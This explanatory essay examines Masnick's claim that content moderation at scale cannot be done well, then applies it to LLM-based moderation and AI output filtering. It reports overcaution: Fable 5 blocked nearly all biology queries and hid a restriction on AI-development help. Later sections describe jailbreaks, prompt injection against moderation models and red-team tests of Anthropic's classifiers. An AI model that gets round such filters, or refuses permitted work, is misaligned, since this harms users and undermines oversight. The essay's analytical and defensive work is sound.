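# Masnick's Impossibility Theorem on content moderation and its application to AI

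## What did Masnick claim, and does his argument hold?

Content moderation is deciding which user posts an online service removes, limits, labels or leaves up. Large social media companies do it with written rules, paid reviewers and software. In November 2019 Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology policy site Techdirt, argued that no company can do this well once the volume of posts is large enough, and he called the argument Masnick's Impossibility Theorem. People now apply it to artificial intelligence in disputes over whether AI can take over moderation, whether AI companies can stop their models from producing harmful material, and whether those companies should be liable when they fail.

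Masnick takes part in the policy debate over moderation through Techdirt, which publishes news and opinion about technology, business and law. His posts on moderation mostly answer politicians and journalists who think the companies could fix the problem if they cared to. Much of the debate concerns Section 230, a 1996 US law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post and for moderating it. Masnick wrote in Techdirt's *Platforms, Speech And Truth* (2018) that the law both lets platforms moderate and encourages them to. The theorem is a claim about what moderators can achieve, so accepting or rejecting it doesn't commit a reader to a position on whether Section 230 should change.

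### The claim

The central claim of *Masnick's Impossibility Theorem* (2019) is that "content moderation at scale is impossible to do well." More specifically, Masnick writes that it "will always end up frustrating very large segments of the population" and will never match what anyone would consider the "proper" level of moderation.

Masnick also says that companies should not give up on moderating and that they can do it better than they do, two disclaimers that people who cite the theorem often omit. He objects to the expectation, common among politicians and journalists, that companies should meet a standard he thinks nobody can meet.

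Masnick had been making this point on Techdirt since at least the spring of 2018, before he gave it a name. That August, in *Before You Talk About How Easy Content Moderation Is*, he called consistent, error-free moderation an impossible request. The closest forerunner of the theorem is *Internet Content Moderation Isn't Politically Biased, It's Just Impossible To Do Well* (2018), which responded to the charge that platforms silence conservatives on purpose. It argued instead, roughly, that an unmoderated platform fills with junk and people leave, but moderating it requires context. In this account, a company operating at scale needs rules that thousands of low-paid reviewers can apply in seconds. No such rules fit all content, so the reviewers make many mistakes. People moderated by mistake complain, as do trolls moderated correctly, and the company looks bad in both cases. The article called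 moderation "nearly impossible to do well", but Masnick had dropped the "nearly" by November 2019.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, made a similar argument in *Content Moderation is Broken. Let Us Count the Ways* (2019), which can be mistaken for Masnick's work because Techdirt republished it. The EFF doesn't mention a theorem and claims more cautiously that getting moderation right "may be impossible" at the scale of some companies.

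### The three grounds

Masnick starts with the people whose posts come down. They chose to post the material, so presumably they thought it belonged there, and nearly all of them will object to losing it. A company can't escape by moderating nothing, because spam, abuse and harassment soon fill an unmoderated space and many users want protection from them. Whichever policy the company picks, a large group ends up unhappy. (Masnick would rather give users their own moderation controls, though he concedes that most people have neither the time nor the wish to keep adjusting them.)

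Complaints about moderation are good evidence of frustration but weak evidence of bad moderation. A spammer may be furious about losing an account that the company was right to remove. In 2018, Masnick himself distinguished users caught in the crossfire, who have reason to complain, from trolls who complain about sound decisions. His 2019 post groups them together, so an observer can't tell from the size of the unhappy group how many decisions were wrong.

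Masnick next argues that moderation is subjective. Many posts fall in gray areas where reasonable people differ, and judging them requires knowing who is speaking, to whom, and about what. A large company has to work from rules, which leave little room for such context. Reviewers also have little time. Techdirt cited a report that Facebook expected its reviewers to get through 5,000 items a day, which works out to less than six seconds each over an eight-hour shift.

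Two decisions at Facebook, which Masnick took from an episode of the podcast Radiolab, show how hard it is to apply a moderation rule consistently. The company banned gore, which it defined as images showing a person's insides on the outside. After the Boston Marathon bombing, a photograph that clearly broke this rule went viral. The moderation team wanted it down, but executives overruled them because it was newsworthy. Later a video of a beheading in Mexico spread, and many Mexicans wanted the world to see it because their government and press were hiding the violence. The moderators followed the executives' earlier reasoning and left the video up. The press attacked Facebook for it, and executives reversed the team again, as Techdirt recounts. A rule that yields both outcomes is hard to write, especially one that a reviewer could apply in six seconds.

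Masnick relies on a game for direct evidence of disagreement. He and Emma Llansó of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, ran it as an hour-long session at a Washington conference on content moderation in May 2018. *COMO* (2018), a recap on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, puts the audience at about 250. The organizers showed the audience eight posts from a fictional platform, gave them the relevant rule, and asked them to act as the platform's moderators. They could leave each post up, leave it up with a warning, escalate it to someone more senior, or take it down. Masnick reported in 2019 that the audience did not agree unanimously on any of the eight cases.

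That is accurate, but the vote counts tell a more varied story. An attendee's notes, *You Make the Call* (2018), give figures for five of the eight:

| Post | Leave up | Warning | Escalate | Take down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man in a Ku Klux Klan hood advertises a highway clean-up | 12 | 12 | 18 | over 40 |
| User supports same-sex marriage and applies a slur to himself | 83 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Apparent threat to "Janie," with gun emojis | 1 (leave up or warning) | see left | 27 | 57 |
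| Nursing infant, with an invitation to a breast milk network | 65 | 13 | 5 | 1 |
| Fake profile of a drug dealer, which police ask the platform to keep | 7 | 1 | 41 | 22 |

Of the 91 voters, 83 (91%) chose the same answer on the self-applied slur, and 88 would have kept the post online in some form. Voters split about evenly on the Klan post between removal and all the other options. According to the notes, they were most divided over a video of a mass grave, which a nonviolence group had shared with a caption that could have been celebration or bitter irony.

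Unanimity is also a strict test for a large group. If each of 80 voters independently had a 99% chance of picking the most popular answer, all 80 would agree only about 45% of the time. Masnick also says in Techdirt's *There Is No Magic Bullet For Moderating A Social Media Platform* (2018) that he and Llansó designed many of the cases to be challenging. The exercise does show that specialists given the same rule disagree about difficult posts, sometimes badly. But the argument about scale depends heavily on what share of ordinary posts are difficult, which the exercise can't measure.

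Masnick's last argument is that at a fixed error rate, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of decisions. A service that gets 99.9% of its decisions right makes one mistake a day if it makes 1,000 decisions, and 1,000 mistakes if it makes a million. Masnick then cites a report that users upload 350 million photos to Facebook every day. At 99.9% accuracy, Facebook would make 350,000 mistakes a day on those photos. To make only 1,000, it would need to be right about 99.9997% of the time.

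Masnick says these numbers are only illustrative, but the million is close to a real figure. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek reports in *Governing Online Speech* (2021) that Facebook took action on more than 105 million pieces of content in the last quarter of 2020, or about 1.1 million a day. That count excludes spam and fake accounts, which would raise the quarterly total above 2.4 billion, and every post that Facebook considered and left up. Douek cites Masnick's theorem in the same passage and agrees with it.

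### The comparison with Arrow

Masnick borrowed the name from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who around 1950 proved a theorem about voting. Masnick summarizes it as showing that no voting system is perfect, and admits that this is not quite accurate. What Arrow proved is more exact. Take a group of voters, each of whom ranks three or more options, and look for a rule that turns their rankings into one ranking for the group. Arrow asked that the rule satisfy some modest conditions:

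- It must produce a consistent group ranking whatever rankings the voters hold.
- If every voter prefers A to B, the group ranking must put A above B.
- The group's order of A and B must depend only on how voters rank those two, and not on where they place C.
- No single voter's preferences may always decide the result.

No rule satisfies all of them. Majority voting illustrates the problem. Suppose three users rank what a platform should do with a disputed post. The first prefers removing it, then labeling it, then leaving it up. The second prefers labeling, then leaving it up, then removal. The third dislikes half-measures and prefers leaving it up, then removal, then labeling. Two of the three prefer removal to a label, two prefer a label to leaving it up, and two prefer leaving it up to removal. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so they don't give the platform a group ranking to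 act on.

Masnick says that he won't formalize his theorem, which he calls "a sort of play on" Arrow's, and he states no conditions and derives no contradiction. A designer can learn from Arrow's proof exactly which requirements conflict, and so which ones could be given up. Arrow's result also doesn't depend on size, since the circle above needs only three people, whereas Masnick's arithmetic depends on size entirely. Both share the idea that a single decision cannot honor everybody's preferences. That idea hardly needs a theorem, because if two users want opposite things done with the same post and the platform must do one thing for everyone, one of them won't get what they want.

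### Disagreement and error

Masnick makes two arguments, which differ in strength. The first is that people want different rules, so any common rule will displease many of them. The second is that reviewers and software sometimes misapply whatever rule the company has chosen, and on a large platform even a small error rate produces many mistakes.

Better technology cannot remove the disagreement. A perfect system would apply the company's rule exactly as intended, and everyone who dislikes the rule would still be unhappy. Douek told Justin Hendrix (2022), on *The Sunday Show*, that societies have argued over the rules for speech for centuries and that she doesn't expect everyone ever to agree. Masnick overstates his case slightly when he says that moderation will fail to match the proper level "of anyone," since a platform's owner could in principle impose their own taste. But other people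 would be making millions of decisions for the owner, who would soon object to some of them.

The error rate, by contrast, can be lowered with more reviewers, more time for each post and better software, and Masnick's reasoning sets no lower limit on it. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy would cut his 350,000 daily mistakes to 35,000. His arithmetic shows that some mistakes will remain at any rate a company is likely to achieve, but that is a much weaker claim than "impossible to do well."

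Masnick's complaint about missing context covers two kinds of difficulty, and the conference cases include both. Some people escalated the threat to "Janie" because they did not know that a "PFA" is an order protecting someone from an abuser. A reviewer who knows that will read the post very differently, so better tools or training can fix this sort of gap. In another case, a world leader boasted about using nuclear weapons against a rival, on a platform that banned specific, credible threats. Everyone had the facts but disagreed over whether a head of state's threat should count, and that kind of disagreement is permanent.

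A company can make two kinds of moderation error: a wrongful block, which removes acceptable content, and a miss, which leaves harmful content up. According to a study for the European Parliament that Douek quotes, reducing one usually increases the other at a given level of technical performance. Facebook made many errors of both kinds after it banned advertisements for medical face masks in March 2020. Its automated systems blocked volunteers who were sewing masks for hospital staff, while scammers' mask advertisements kept running. Better software eases the trade-off, but in the meantime a company has to choose which error it prefers. That choice depends on values, so people who disagree about values will also disagree about which errors to tolerate.

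Masnick's claim is about moderation "at scale," but his first two grounds also apply to a forum of fifty people, where members still resent losing their posts and disagree about taste. Yet Techdirt's *The Impossibility Of Content Moderation Extends To The People* (2019) allows that moderation of smaller communities "can work," and quotes the founder of the discussion site MetaFilter, who had six people checking hundreds of reported posts a day. That is fewer than 170 per moderator, compared with 5,000 at Facebook. Scale seems to make moderation worse by reducing the time and local knowledge behind each decision and by multiplying the mistakes, and perhaps also by bringing together people whose standards differ more. Breaking up the big platforms would help with some of this, but Douek points out that the total volume of speech would keep growing wherever people posted it.

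### Objections

Masnick never defines "well," which makes the theorem hard to refute. If a company halved its errors, a defender could still answer that it wasn't moderating well. Masnick ends his post by saying he will assume the theorem is true unless somebody disproves it, but he does not say what would disprove it.

A defender's best reply is that the two specific parts of the claim supply the standard. On this reading, moderating well means not frustrating any very large group and matching at least somebody's idea of the proper level. The theorem then has definite content and is probably true. But no court or newspaper editor with a large public meets that standard either, so failing to meet it is no reason to condemn or excuse a platform. Masnick's disclaimer that companies can do better assumes some scale of better and worse. Users and regulators need that scale to judge whether a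 company is doing its job, and the theorem doesn't provide one. In Pluralistic's *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (2022), the novelist and activist Cory Doctorow quotes Douek on this difficulty: "The only thing worse than trying to define 'quality' is not trying."

Raw counts and overall accuracy rates can also mislead. A thousand mistakes in a million decisions might be a thousand holiday photos hidden for an hour, or they might include a video of a massacre. If one post in a thousand breaks the rules, a service that removed nothing would be right 99.9% of the time but miss every harmful post. To judge a service, an outsider would need to know the rate of wrongful blocks, the rate of misses, and how much harm each kind of mistake did.

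Masnick has a fair answer here, because the number of mistakes predicts scandal quite well, and the error rate does not. A journalist who looks for bad decisions at Facebook will always find some, and will then ask why Facebook didn't find them first. Kate Klonick, a law professor whom Masnick quoted in 2018, similarly observed that when a company moderates posts 40 million times a day, the chance that one wrong call becomes a scandal is far higher. But the number of mistakes is a poor measure of competence, and a company that cites the theorem after each scandal has not yet shown that its error rate is low.

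Another objection is that people should judge platforms as they judge courts, by their procedures, the reasons they give and the chance to appeal. Courts also make huge numbers of decisions and get many wrong, yet nobody concludes that justice at scale is impossible to do well. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) accepts that courts make errors, since no legal system guarantees an accurate decision and the burden of proof is itself a choice about which errors to prefer. But she rejects the conclusion, arguing that more individual review would produce "accountability theatre rather than actual accountability."

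Douek's evidence includes a figure from the Oversight Board, the independent body that Facebook set up to hear appeals. Twenty times as many people appealed over the removal of their own content as over a decision to leave up someone else's. This is surely because people care more about their own posts, not because Facebook was twenty times worse at removing posts than at leaving them alone. A system built on appeals will therefore correct wrongful blocks and mostly ignore misses. Appeals are also slow, while removals are very fast. Partway through her conversation with Hendrix, Douek estimated that Facebook had made something like 300,000 take-down decisions since they began talking.

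Douek wants scrutiny of the whole system instead. In Doctorow's summary of her proposals, companies would separate the staff who enforce the rules from those responsible for growth and lobbying, publish annual plans, and disclose how their errors are distributed. Reviewers would examine all adverse decisions of one type over a period together to find the fault that produced them. Doctorow found her diagnosis sharper than her remedies. Klonick, who had done much to establish the picture of moderation that Douek criticizes, replied in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023) that calling some things "systemic" and others not is not systems thinking.

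That dispute is about how to hold companies to account, and both positions are consistent with Masnick's claim. Douek starts from the premise that errors are inevitable, and asks which error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error a platform should prefer. When she wrote in 2021, outsiders could not answer these questions for any large platform because nobody had verified the companies' claims about their own accuracy.

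## Can AI do content moderation well at scale?

Platforms have long used software to block spam, match known illegal images and flag posts that resemble earlier violations. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that produces and classifies language. A company can give an LLM a written policy and a post, and ask whether the post breaks the policy. This might ease two of the problems Masnick described, missing context and the large number of errors, although people would still disagree about what the policy should be.

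### How an LLM applies a policy

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) proposed a method in which policy experts write a rule and label a small set of example posts. GPT-4, the company's language model, then labels the same posts according to the rule, without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask the model to explain its reasoning and look for ambiguity in the rule. For example, if the rule bans selling weapons and GPT-4 flags an advertisement for a kitchen knife, the experts might add an exception for household tools. They revise and retest the rule until they are satisfied.

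The company can then apply the finished policy to live posts. To handle large volumes, it can train a much smaller model on GPT-4's labels. OpenAI said that the method cut the time for a policy change from months to hours, made labels more consistent and spared moderators some of the mental strain. It also warned that the model could have picked up biases in training and that people should keep checking the results.

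Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?* (2024) reports that, in OpenAI's own comparison, GPT-4 performed about as well as lightly trained human moderators but worse than experienced, well-trained ones. Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's early rules and later worked on safety policy at OpenAI, told a Harvard audience in March 2024 that outsourced moderators are typically poorly paid and inadequately trained. AI that matched them would be useful, but a company could also improve moderation by training its moderators properly.

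### Masnick's reply

Masnick responded in Techdirt's *OpenAI Says GPT-4 Is Great For Content Moderation* that such tools would "absolutely" help moderation teams, but that OpenAI sounded naively optimistic. He welcomed faster policy changes but wrote that they did not address most of the other problems of moderating at scale. Techdirt had released a browser game that May, Moderator Mayhem, in which an AI joins a couple of rounds to "help" the moderators and makes its own mistakes.

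Masnick's biggest question was about consistency. An LLM can give different answers to the same input, and users already complain that platforms treat similar posts differently. He also doubted that a model could recognize bad actors who imitate good ones. These users write abusive posts that look innocent, and when the platform acts, they say it has treated them unfairly. Some moderation professionals talk of an "I wasn't born yesterday" test for this behavior, and Masnick saw little or no sign that AI could pass it.

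He was equally skeptical of the model's explanations. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain most moderation decisions, and GPT-4 will readily give an explanation. But nobody can tell whether it is accurate or just what the person asking wants to hear. Just Security was more hopeful, suggesting that outsiders could audit moderation more easily if they could question the system about its decisions.

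Masnick also quoted two experts with favorable views of GPT-4 from a report by the journalist Casey Newton. Willner, who had recently left OpenAI and whom its post thanks for his help, said that GPT-4 was probably not more accurate than he was, but that it was competitive with the median working moderator in at least some categories and would probably improve soon. Alex Stamos, then director of the Stanford Internet Observatory, said his students had tested GPT-4 against their own models and Google's Perspective tool. GPT-4 often did best and worked "shockingly well," though it answered in paragraphs and the students were used to a simple score. Masnick trusted both men but worried that companies would ignore their caveats and rely on AI completely.

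### Measured accuracy

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, September 2026) presents a much better test. The team collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Two researchers independently labeled each post under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements. The team then gave several models the policy and compared their decisions with the human labels.

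The most informative part of the test is a random sample of 1,000 posts, of which the researchers judged 2.7% unsafe:

| System | Share of unsafe posts it flagged | Share of its flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 67% | 55% |
| Gemma 4 | 67% | 42% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 62% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 | 58% | 31% |
| Bluesky's existing system | 12% | 100% |

At these rates, Gemini 3.5 caught about 18 of the 27 unsafe posts and wrongly flagged about 15 acceptable ones. It was right about 97.6% of the time, barely more than the 97.3% a system that flagged nothing would have scored. But it caught several times as many violations as Bluesky's system, which combines software with human moderators. The sample had only 27 unsafe posts, though, so a single post changes the catch rate by almost four percentage points.

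The models did better on other kinds of posts. None of them flagged any of 1,000 posts from verified organizations such as news outlets and universities. The researchers also picked 1,000 unlabeled posts that resembled ones Bluesky had labeled. About 35% of these were unsafe. Gemini 3.5 flagged 87% of the unsafe posts, and 80% of its flags were correct.

With only short descriptions of the forbidden categories, the models flagged too much. Adding specific rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and brought the better models closer to the human labels. This supports OpenAI's advice to keep revising the policy.

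The researchers used a setting that makes a model's output close to deterministic, which removes much of the randomness Masnick complained about. Between 95% and 96% of a model's decisions stayed the same when the researchers varied how much of the policy they supplied. But different models disagreed over gray areas. Gemma 4 labeled some posts rude that Qwen 3.5 labeled safe, and the two relied on different rules when they disagreed. A platform that uses a single model would treat similar posts more consistently, but its choice of model would decide many of the cases on which reasonable people differ.

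Majumdar and colleagues found that models which reached the same decision tended to cite the same rules to explain it. That is mildly reassuring, but a model could reach its decision in some other way and then find a rule to fit. The researchers also didn't test the models against people trying to fool them. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) points to prompt injection, in which a user writes text that the model treats as an instruction. The paper adds that the model's developer can set instructions that take priority over the platform's policy, and argues that a prompt can't guarantee that the model will follow the policy.

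### When violations are rare

On a large platform, a classifier that is right 99.9% of the time could still be wrong in half of its removals. Suppose users upload 350 million posts in a day, 0.1% of them (350,000) break the rules, and the classifier is equally accurate on violations and acceptable posts. It would remove 349,650 violations and miss only 350. But it would also wrongly remove 0.1% of the 349.65 million acceptable posts, or another 349,650.

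This happens because acceptable posts outnumber violations by 999 to one. If 2.7% of posts broke the rules, as in the Bluesky sample, only about 3.5% of the same classifier's removals would be wrong. An accuracy figure is therefore little help in estimating how many removals are wrong unless the company also reports how common violations are.

The LLMs in the Bluesky test also fell well short of 99.9%. Gemini 3.5 wrongly flagged about 1.5% of the acceptable posts in the random sample. At that rate, it would wrongly block more than five million posts a day on the imaginary platform while catching fewer than 235,000 violations. This estimate is rough because error rates may differ between networks, and a company could require more confidence before removing anything, although it would then miss more violations.

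The numbers look much better when people check what the software flags. The 99.9% classifier would flag 699,300 posts a day, which 140 reviewers could check at Facebook's reported pace of 5,000 each. At MetaFilter's pace of fewer than 170 each, the job would take more than 4,100 people. A big company could afford that many, and each reviewer would have time to consider context. No company could review all 350 million posts that carefully. This is the strongest case for using AI as Masnick suggested, to help human teams, although reviewers who see only flagged posts will not find what the software misses.

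### Meta's change in 2026

Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools are built on LLMs. Meta said that in early tests they caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. They also worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online. Meta promised to deploy each system only after it consistently beat existing methods, and to keep people in charge of the riskiest decisions, such as appeals from users whose accounts it had disabled.

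By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to an Axios report cited in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Meta wanted the share to exceed 90% for some formats by the end of the year.

Several unnamed Meta employees gave the Guardian a much less favorable account in November. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026) summarizes their complaints. Layoffs had left "skeleton teams," some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. The AI systems handled nuance poorly, especially outside English, and often removed posts that should have stayed up. Getting a mistake fixed had become harder, even for users who knew someone at Meta. One employee said software can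 make mistakes on a greater scale because it works faster than people.

Meta replied that in its own latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations, and that users can appeal. Both accounts could be true. If software makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision but 15% more decisions, the total number of mistakes stays about the same, and it rises if the software makes even more decisions. An average can also hide poor results in particular languages. The Guardian did not publish the data behind the 13% figure, so outsiders can hardly check Meta's accuracy any better than they could in 2021, when Douek complained about this.

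The Guardian also cited Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors digital censorship, which documented 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. Bot Mutiny notes that the report does not specify how many of these cases involved AI. Meta said that most of the takedowns in Brazil, one of the countries the group tracked, were to comply with court orders or electoral rules. The takedown counts are therefore weak evidence about the software. The employees' statements are better evidence because they describe the systems from inside, but they include no error rates.

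The EFF returned to the subject in July 2026 with *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*. York and McSherry (2026) accept that companies will keep using AI and ask under what conditions they should. They think models could become more precise and reduce both kinds of error, but "the jury is still out." The second of their two posts cites leaked documents showing that Meta's older software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. That figure predates the LLM systems, but it is a good reason to ask Meta for results in each language. They recommend that AI help human moderators without replacing them, that companies audit their systems for bias, and that people decide appeals. They also urge lawmakers not to pass laws that effectively require automated moderation.

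### Whether to automate at all

The media scholar Tarleton Gillespie raises a different objection in *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale*, which is that even if companies could automate moderation effectively, it is not clear that they should. Higher accuracy would not resolve this objection. Gillespie is responding to companies' frequent use of their platforms' size to justify automation, as though size made it inevitable. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, adds that Meta's scale itself resulted from the company's decisions to grow.

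Neumann and colleagues give some reasons for keeping people involved. Besides applying rules, moderators argue over hard cases, hear appeals and revise the rules as a community's norms change. Volunteers who stop doing this work lose the knowledge that made them good at it, and a community may start rewriting its rules to suit the model. An LLM also cannot take responsibility for a decision. Just Security warns that governments could use cheap and accurate moderation to silence dissidents more efficiently.

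Human moderation has serious drawbacks too. Reviewers look at horrific material all day, and former moderators in Kenya who took legal action against Meta said they had earned as little as $1.50 an hour. Sparing people that work is a strong reason to automate some of it. The case for human judgment is much stronger for writing rules, hearing appeals and deciding disputed posts than for reviewing repeated copies of the same beheading video.

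### Controls in users' hands

Masnick would prefer to take many of these decisions away from platforms. His *Protocols Not Platforms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2019) proposed that social networks work more like email. Gmail and Outlook users can write to each other because both services follow shared technical standards, called protocols, and anyone can switch services without losing touch with their contacts. On a social network built this way, many organizations could offer competing filters for the same posts. A user might choose one from a civil liberties group and adjust it. People who distrusted the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones could have filtered him out early while his fans kept listening, and no company would have had to decide for everyone.

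Letting users choose their own filters is a good answer to disagreement about the rules, because the platform no longer has to make the same decision for everyone. But each filter would still make errors, and it would protect only the people who use it. If a group shares a woman's home address so that its members can harass her, her own filter will not stop them from seeing it.

The other difficulty is the burden on users, which Masnick conceded when he proposed the theorem. The protocols essay also warned that complexity could make the idea fail, and proposed letting third parties handle most of the work for users.

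AI assistants may now do some content moderation. In Techdirt's *AI Might Be Our Best Shot At Taking Back The Open Web* (March 2026), Masnick describes building his own software by telling an AI coding agent what he wants. One of his tools scans Bluesky for anything that might need his attention and sends him a morning briefing, which is possible because Bluesky uses an open protocol. He also addresses the objection that users would then depend on AI companies instead of social media companies. He replies that people can run open models on their own machines, and that these trail the best models by only six months to a year. The article isn't about moderation, but a user could similarly ask an assistant to build a filter for a kind of post they don't want to see.

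The Bluesky results suggest that this is technically feasible. Gemma 4, which anyone can download and run, caught as many unsafe posts as Gemini 3.5, though with more false alarms. It processed about 49 posts a minute on the researchers' equipment with the full policy in its prompt, which is plenty for one person's feed. But the models needed detailed rules to avoid flagging too much, and the policy in that test was about 3,000 words long. Few people will write one that detailed for themselves. They would also have to look through the hidden posts now and then to find the filter's mistakes.

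An AI assistant can do most of the technical work, but users still have to decide what they want and check that they are getting it. Masnick acknowledges that building tools this way takes clear thinking and precise description, which come more easily to a professional writer than to most people. Many users will probably keep the filter that comes with their app, and the company that supplies it will again make moderation decisions for millions of people.

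## Can AI companies filter out every harmful output?

A social media company moderates what its users write, while an AI company must also moderate what its own model writes. Output filtering refers to the measures an AI company uses to try to stop its model from producing harmful material. Like moderation, it can fail in two ways. It can refuse an acceptable request (a wrongful block) or let a harmful output through (a miss).

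No known filter catches every harmful output. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully resistant to jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. Anthropic has an interest in keeping expectations low, but it has also published figures on how often its filters fail.

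### How the filters work

Anthropic uses several imperfect defenses together. It trains the model to decline dangerous requests. It also runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and can stop the model from answering. And it reviews users' past activity for patterns of misuse, since a series of requests can be dangerous even if each one looks harmless. To find such patterns, Anthropic began in June 2026 to keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days. Business customers could previously negotiate to have none of their traffic kept, and Masnick wrote on Techdirt that the change scared away some large companies.

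The company trains its "constitutional classifiers" on examples generated from a written list of what to allow and what to block. The early version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) checked prompts and answers separately. But some answers look harmless unless they are read with the prompt, so *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced classifiers that judge the two together while the model is still writing.

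The final system works in two stages to save computing power. A probe, a detector that needs very little computation, monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, a small language model. The system then combines the two scores to determine whether to block. It adds only 3.5% as much computation as the older system did.

### Measured errors

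Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems by having testers try to get past the filters with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as high-risk if it drew answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Refusals per million live queries | High-risk attacks found | Attempts by testers |
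|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer checked separately | 730 | 13 | 695,000 |
| Prompt and answer checked together | 380 | 2 | 226,000 |
| Checked together, in two stages | 360 | 5 | 569,000 |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 500 | 1 | 198,000 |

The final system would have refused 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 over a month of real traffic. That figure includes correct refusals, so it would have wrongly blocked at most 0.05% of queries. At that rate, a service with 100 million queries a day would still refuse 50,000 of them.

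The number of successful attacks is weaker evidence of how often the filter misses harmful content. Every attempt came from someone trying to break the filter, and an attacker who succeeds once can use the same method again. The counts are also very small. At the previous two-stage system's rate, testers would have found about 1.7 high-risk attacks in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one is weak evidence of improvement.

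Nobody in the test found a universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning one that worked on all eight questions. Testers in the bounty program hadn't found one for the previous system either, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A test that finds no universal jailbreak therefore shows only that those testers didn't find one in the time they had.

### Choosing a threshold

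A classifier gives each exchange a score, and the company sets the threshold at which the system blocks it. Suppose a pharmacologist asks how a snake venom lowers blood pressure, and a poisoner asks a well-disguised version of the same question. If both questions score 0.6, a threshold of 0.5 blocks both and a threshold of 0.7 lets both through. This problem arises in real research, since scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom, as Anthropic noted in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

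Anthropic blocks some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls this a "safety margin." When it released its model Fable 5 in June 2026, the margin was so wide that it blocked almost all biology queries. In August the company rewrote the rules for the classifier that flags these requests, retrained it, and cut biology-related blocks by about 85%. People could then get help with lab results and symptoms, but not with professional work in virology or toxicology.

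Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally catches dangerous requests. But its announcement gives no miss rate for either version, so readers can't tell how much of the 85% came from better distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones and how much from letting more dangerous ones through.

### Masnick's three grounds

Masnick's first point was that people resent losing their posts. Refusals annoy people too, and Anthropic acknowledged that many users found Fable 5's safeguards too broad. But a refusal is private, and the user can rephrase the request or try another model. Fable 5 reduces the annoyance by passing blocked requests to a less capable Claude model. Anthropic can also set different rules for different people, while a social network usually has to make one decision about a post for everyone who might see it. For example, Anthropic gives vetted security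 organizations Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards.

Users can only complain about blocks they know about. One of Fable 5's safeguards originally restricted help with developing advanced AI models without any notice to the user. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologized, made the restriction visible, and warned that users might see more wrongful blocks as it refined its classifiers. If the restriction had stayed hidden, a lack of complaints would not have been evidence of its accuracy.

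The argument from subjectivity applies to AI almost unchanged. Hardly anyone wants a chatbot to help build a biological weapon, but people disagree about how much legitimate research a company should block to prevent it. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. A classifier can't determine why someone is asking, and a malicious user will give a respectable reason.

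Masnick's arithmetic also works for wrongful blocks, such as the 50,000 daily refusals in the example above. But it underestimates how many harmful outputs a filter will miss, because it treats mistakes as random.

### Where filtering differs from moderation

Attackers deliberately look for a filter's mistakes. If each attempt had a one in 198,000 chance of finding a high-risk attack, a million attempts would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one. Platforms also face determined spammers and trolls, but an AI company has to assume that some people will keep probing its filter until it fails, so it monitors accounts. Anthropic aims to make the search slow and expensive enough that it can catch attackers before they use a jailbreak widely.

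A moderator's mistake usually affects one post, but a flaw in an AI model or its filter is present for every user, so one person who discovers a jailbreak can share it with thousands. The company's fix also reaches every user at once.

Some misses would be so harmful that the error rate is a poor guide. If a company thinks that helping one person build a biological weapon would be as bad as ten million wrongful blocks, it should accept up to that many to prevent it. This can justify a wide safety margin, but the company can't calculate how wide it should be, because nobody knows how many disasters a given margin would prevent.

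AI companies have more control over their output than platforms have over users' posts, and this is the difference that most weakens the theorem as an excuse. A platform has to sort posts that other people wrote, whereas an AI company makes the output itself and can retrain the model, block an entire subject, turn off a feature or decide not to release the model.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic announced the first of its Mythos models in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organizations. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that a general release would be dangerous. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) called the announcement self-serving, and Masnick placed it somewhere between marketing hype and appropriate caution.

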